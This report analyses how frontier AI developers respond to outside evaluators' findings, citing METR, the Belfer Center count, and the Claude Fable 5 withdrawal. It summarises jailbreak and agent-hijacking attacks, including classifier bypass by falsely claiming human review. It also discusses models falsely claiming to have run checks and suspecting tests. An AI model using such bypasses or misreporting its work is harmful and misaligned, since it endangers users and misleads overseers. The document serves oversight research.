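The missing evidence matters because METR's estimate was close to a threshold that Anthropic had used. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

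If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.6 times as fast. If progress is three times as fast, the same share means AI alone has made it 2.2 times as fast. METR's interval therefore includes values on both sides of a doubling, and whether AI alone has doubled the pace depends on how much of the increase comes from AI. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision not to treat Mythos 5.2 as having crossed its threshold for this risk. The estimate makes his objection reasonable but doesn't establish whether the model crossed the threshold.

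#### Disagreement outside the system cards

METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning more openly in its separate reviews than Anthropic's card summaries suggest. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of the company's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

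METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's September cards didn't include this disagreement, which METR published only in November.

A short test of a new model and a review of a company's whole argument assess different things, and METR had more information by November, so the absence of the criticism from the cards does not show that Anthropic edited it out. Still, readers who saw only the word "consistent" in the September summaries would have had no reason to expect such a disagreement.

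#### Getting the evaluator's findings right

A developer can also misreport an evaluator's findings by accident. For example, Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card to match the latest version of the report by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare that matters morally.

The reference to a latest version suggests that Eleos had revised its report while Anthropic was preparing the card. Such mistakes are easy to make when several outside groups are working to the same release date. METR reduces the risk by signing off on its text and publishing it on its own website, where readers can compare the two versions. Summaries also need checking against the developer's own findings. In June, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the main text rated it "very low".

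### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have started giving some evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

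In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a developer releases a new top model every two or three months, a two-month delay can matter as much as a redaction, because the finding may describe a model the developer is about to replace.

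This access could solve some of the problems with testing through an API. An embedded evaluator could examine incidents inside the company, compare successive versions of a model during training and ask why a result changed. It could also study questions that ten days with a finished model would reveal little about. For example, METR recommends investigating whether a developer's training might suppress the evidence of worse misalignment, and whether the agents the developer uses internally could cause serious harm without anyone catching them.

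Because OpenAI uses four groups, its evaluators may also be less likely to all share a blind spot, provided their scopes overlap enough for one to notice what another misses. But METR now works inside both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect assessments of both. Close contact with a developer's staff could also make an evaluator more sympathetic to the company's explanations.

METR can publish its findings but, unlike the regulator that bank examiners work for, it cannot order a company to change its practices.

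## Whether developers act on what evaluators find

When an evaluator reports a weakness, the developer's response can range from a sentence in a system card to the withdrawal of a model.

### Degrees of uptake

| Degree | Example |
|---|---|
| The developer quotes a score | OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with a result on ARC-AGI-3 |
| It prints a finding | OpenAI published Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.5 often showed signs of suspecting a test |
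| It uses a finding in a risk judgement | Anthropic cited METR's work when it rated the AI R&D risk of Mythos 5.1 as low |
| It changes a model or safeguard | OpenAI fixed two flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent |
| It delays or withdraws a release | Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks, under a government order |

It is much harder to tell whether a finding influenced a developer's risk judgement than whether the developer reported it. A developer has used a finding only if a different result would have led to a different decision, and developers seldom say what that result would be.

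A developer can also change a model without crediting anyone. Anthropic dropped part of its business training before releasing Opus 4.8, but only an unattributed post connects that decision to Andon Labs.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. Even when outsiders do the testing, the developer may decide how serious the results are. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that outside testers gave Google DeepMind their analyses and raw data, and that the company's own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

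### The Belfer Center's count

The most systematic attempt to measure developers' responses is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

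| Group | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without an adequate public response | 154 (86.0%) |

An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' public safety frameworks. Developers can't easily dismiss that standard, because they wrote it. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

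To count as a company response, an action had to be a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and be proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model claims to have run checks that it never ran. The finding would be one of the 154 if the developer:

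- said only that it takes honesty seriously
- added a warning to its documentation, and the researchers judged this too little for the risk
- retrained the model and told nobody
- retrained the model and announced that it was more honest, without mentioning the evaluator.

The remaining 25 significant findings (14%) received an adequate public response. The researchers also documented policymakers using 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

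### What the 86% figure leaves open

The figure is the share of significant findings without an adequate, credited, public fix, so the share that developers ignored could be much lower. If developers quietly fixed 65 of the 154 (42%), they acted on just over half of the significant findings.

Confidentiality can also hide evidence of how a developer responded. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing gpt-oss, its downloadable model, and recommended clearer criteria for the company's risk thresholds. METR's discussion of how OpenAI followed up originally referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so without changing its conclusions, but its published review lacks some of the evidence about the follow-up.

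Under the study's definition, a finding also counts as unanswered if the developer changes nothing because it has shown publicly that the finding is harmless.

The overall rate also weights every significant finding equally. Suppose 20 of the 179 were severe, and developers responded adequately to 18 of those and to seven of the other 159. The overall rate would still be 14%, although developers had dealt with 90% of the severe findings. The rate would also be 14% if they had responded adequately to 25 of the less severe findings and none of the severe ones.

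Academics often test models behind the frontier, so some findings may concern models that a developer was about to retire. Fixing an old model may not be worthwhile, but its successor could have the same weakness.

The sample contains only published findings, so it misses problems that evaluators reported privately and developers fixed before anyone published them. It also misses findings that were never published at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) relays in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

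The definition requires developers to document a mitigation but not to show that it works, so some of the 25 responses counted as adequate may have fixed very little.

The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually can't tell what happened to a serious finding, but weak evidence about how often developers act. The Belfer Center researchers likewise conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

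No developer appears to have replied to the study publicly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's general position that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but don't replace them. A company can reasonably weigh an outside finding against evidence that only its own staff have seen. But unless it explains its decision, nobody outside can tell whether it considered the finding carefully and disagreed or simply neglected it.

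### Changes that developers credited to outsiders

The best-documented changes concern security and safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two of them. CAISI is the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's experts found two security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

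OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It doesn't mention a retest, though a basic one would have taken little work. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of ten more attempts all failing would have been only about 0.1%.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse did include retesting. From May 2025, its experts looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They attacked prototypes of the safeguards, then attacked again after OpenAI had strengthened them. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to fix the product's configuration, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain some of its classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers).

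OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is better evidence than a fix with no retest, but OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after the fixes.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a narrow fix and a broader one. Government testers found that they could get past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this weakness. When the testers developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. Even so, the testers later used an automated system to turn a weaker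 jailbreak into an effective universal one.

The two companies published these accounts on the same day. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, publicised them as examples of concrete improvements. The accounts are probably not typical, since companies are more likely to write about findings they handled well. Security flaws are also easier to fix, and to credit to an evaluator, than a tendency such as lying, because the evaluator can hand over an attack that either works or doesn't.

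#### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

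Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic considers the finding minor because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government took it more seriously. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. CNAS calls this the first use of such powers on an AI model and says the flaw's severity remains contested.

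An outside finding can therefore lead to a frontier model being withdrawn from the market, but in this case the withdrawal required a government order. The strength of the response is weak evidence of how serious the finding was. Amazon's report probably falls outside the Belfer sample, which covered government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

### Fixing the test and not the weakness

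Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the Fable fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. Blocking 99% of attempts that use that technique doesn't show how well the filter would stop a variation on it. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

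Developers can make the same kind of narrow repair to a model's behaviour, even without meaning to. Suppose a model falsely claims to have run a check in 20 of 50 situations, and the evaluator sends the developer all 50. The developer writes thousands of similar situations and retrains the model on them, rewarding honest answers. The retrained model makes the false claim in only one of the original 50. It may have become more honest in general, or it may only have learned how to answer this kind of question.

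To find out which, the evaluator needs two fresh sets of situations. One has the same format as the original. The other offers the same temptation in different work, such as confirming that a figure in a spreadsheet matches its source. These are three possible results:

| False claims in the original 50 | In 50 new situations with the same format | In 50 new situations with different work | Most likely explanation |
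|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | The model memorised the original situations |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | The model learned to be honest in this format |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | The model became more honest, or it recognises all three sets as tests |

The evaluator should write the fresh sets before reporting the finding and keep them private. The old model should also attempt them while it is still available. If the old model makes only three false claims in the different kind of work, three from the new model would show no improvement.

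Testing 50 situations is enough to show that a fix failed completely, but it can easily miss a partial improvement. If retraining halved the true failure rate from 40% to 20%, comparing two sets of 50 situations would detect the change only about 60% of the time.

OpenAI tested its monitoring system against jailbreaks that UK AISI had already found, while UK AISI kept looking for new attacks. But success in biology may not carry over to other areas. In April 2026, UK AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, according to CNAS.

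A retest should also cover the model both with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely test both versions. This matters for Fable 5 because its new classifier blocks certain requests but leaves the model's underlying abilities intact, so anyone who gets past the classifier can still use them.

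The retest also needs harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Proposals for a duty to respond

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a digital rights group, notes that an assessment against defined standards can motivate voluntary changes, trigger required repairs or determine whether a product may be sold.

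The mildest legal requirement would be for developers to respond to evaluators' findings. OpenAI has done something similar voluntarily. METR notes that the gpt-oss model card states which recommendations from the outside review OpenAI applied, and why. A rule could require the same for every significant finding. The developer would have, for example, 30 days to say what it will change or why it disagrees, and the evaluator would then retest any fix on items the developer hasn't seen.

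This rule would probably not be a heavy burden. The Belfer sample contains 179 significant findings over 42 months, or about four a month across all developers, though the number is likely to grow. The rule would also let developers dispute findings, so Anthropic could have published its case that the Amazon finding was minor.

After the Fable episode, Anthropic made voluntary commitments to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for independent testing. CNAS proposes a standing government process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on models from several developers. They would then rate the attack's severity and match the response to the rating. Testing variants would help catch fixes that work only against the reported technique.

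#### Deciding which findings matter most

If developers have a duty to respond to findings, they need a way to rank them, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Each jailbreak is scored on how much it adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

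If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops and the finding counts as only informational. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably fall into this group, although the government considered it serious enough to restrict the model. Whoever does the scoring therefore has a lot of influence.

The level also depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw is serious before anyone else can find the flaw and scores zero once every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to measure current risk, but if a developer responds slowly, the rating may fall because other companies' models have caught up.

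#### Assurance levels

Even with a duty to respond, outsiders need to know how much confidence to place in an evaluator's conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for this purpose:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company. It matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
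- AAL-2 covers risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take even less on trust. At AAL-4, monitoring would be continuous and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

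They also want each conclusion to come with its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. The conclusions from a retest of Fable's safeguards, for example, would lapse when Anthropic changed the classifier. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Their boards would receive the full report even if the public saw a redacted one.

The levels would clarify how far to trust an audit, but they wouldn't by themselves oblige a company to fix anything. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that audits are effective only if companies use the results in their decisions. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Some of Brundage's many co-authors work for groups that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, and Casper contributed to both this paper and the Belfer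 study.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators work inside the company. An evaluator there could confirm fixes that the company can't describe publicly, which would help show how many of the 154 unanswered findings developers had actually ignored.

### The burden of proof

Some critics object that evaluation regimes let developers keep building and releasing models until an outsider shows that a particular one is dangerous. They argue that when experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could cause a catastrophe, its developers should have to show that it won't. They also point out that companies can cite a clean result as reassurance, even though evaluators don't claim to be able to certify a model as safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also warns that a badly designed assessment system could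 protect AI companies more than people.

Who bears the burden of proof can change a decision even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the highest acceptable rate of some harmful behaviour is one in 1,000, and a model does not misbehave in any of 50 test situations. If outsiders have to prove that the model is dangerous, they cannot do so with this result, and the release goes ahead. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 situations without a failure.

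The critics also argue that evaluations achieve little without laws that compel developers to act, and that work on evaluations diverts effort from passing such laws. Some have said that no outside evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model. The Fable 5 order weakens that claim, although it followed another company's report rather than a formal evaluation.

Defenders of evaluations reply that some laws already exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped make the case for regulation. They add that lawmakers can regulate more easily if competent testers and methods are already in place. Drug regulation in the United States also developed in stages. In 1962, after a public outcry, Congress strengthened an existing regulator and required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective, not just safe.

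The defenders are probably right that evaluations and regulation can support each other, but the Belfer results support the critics on one point. Outsiders had found a significant risk in 179 cases, and in 154 of those they would still have had to work out for themselves whether the developer had acted on it. A duty to respond would make developers provide that information. They are much better placed to do so than outsiders because they hold most of the data, logs and access that an evaluation requires, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes.

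No feasible test can rule out very rare catastrophic failures, so requiring developers to prove safety through testing alone before release would amount to a ban. Some of the critics would welcome a ban, but anyone who wants a strict burden of proof without one has to say what other evidence would be enough.
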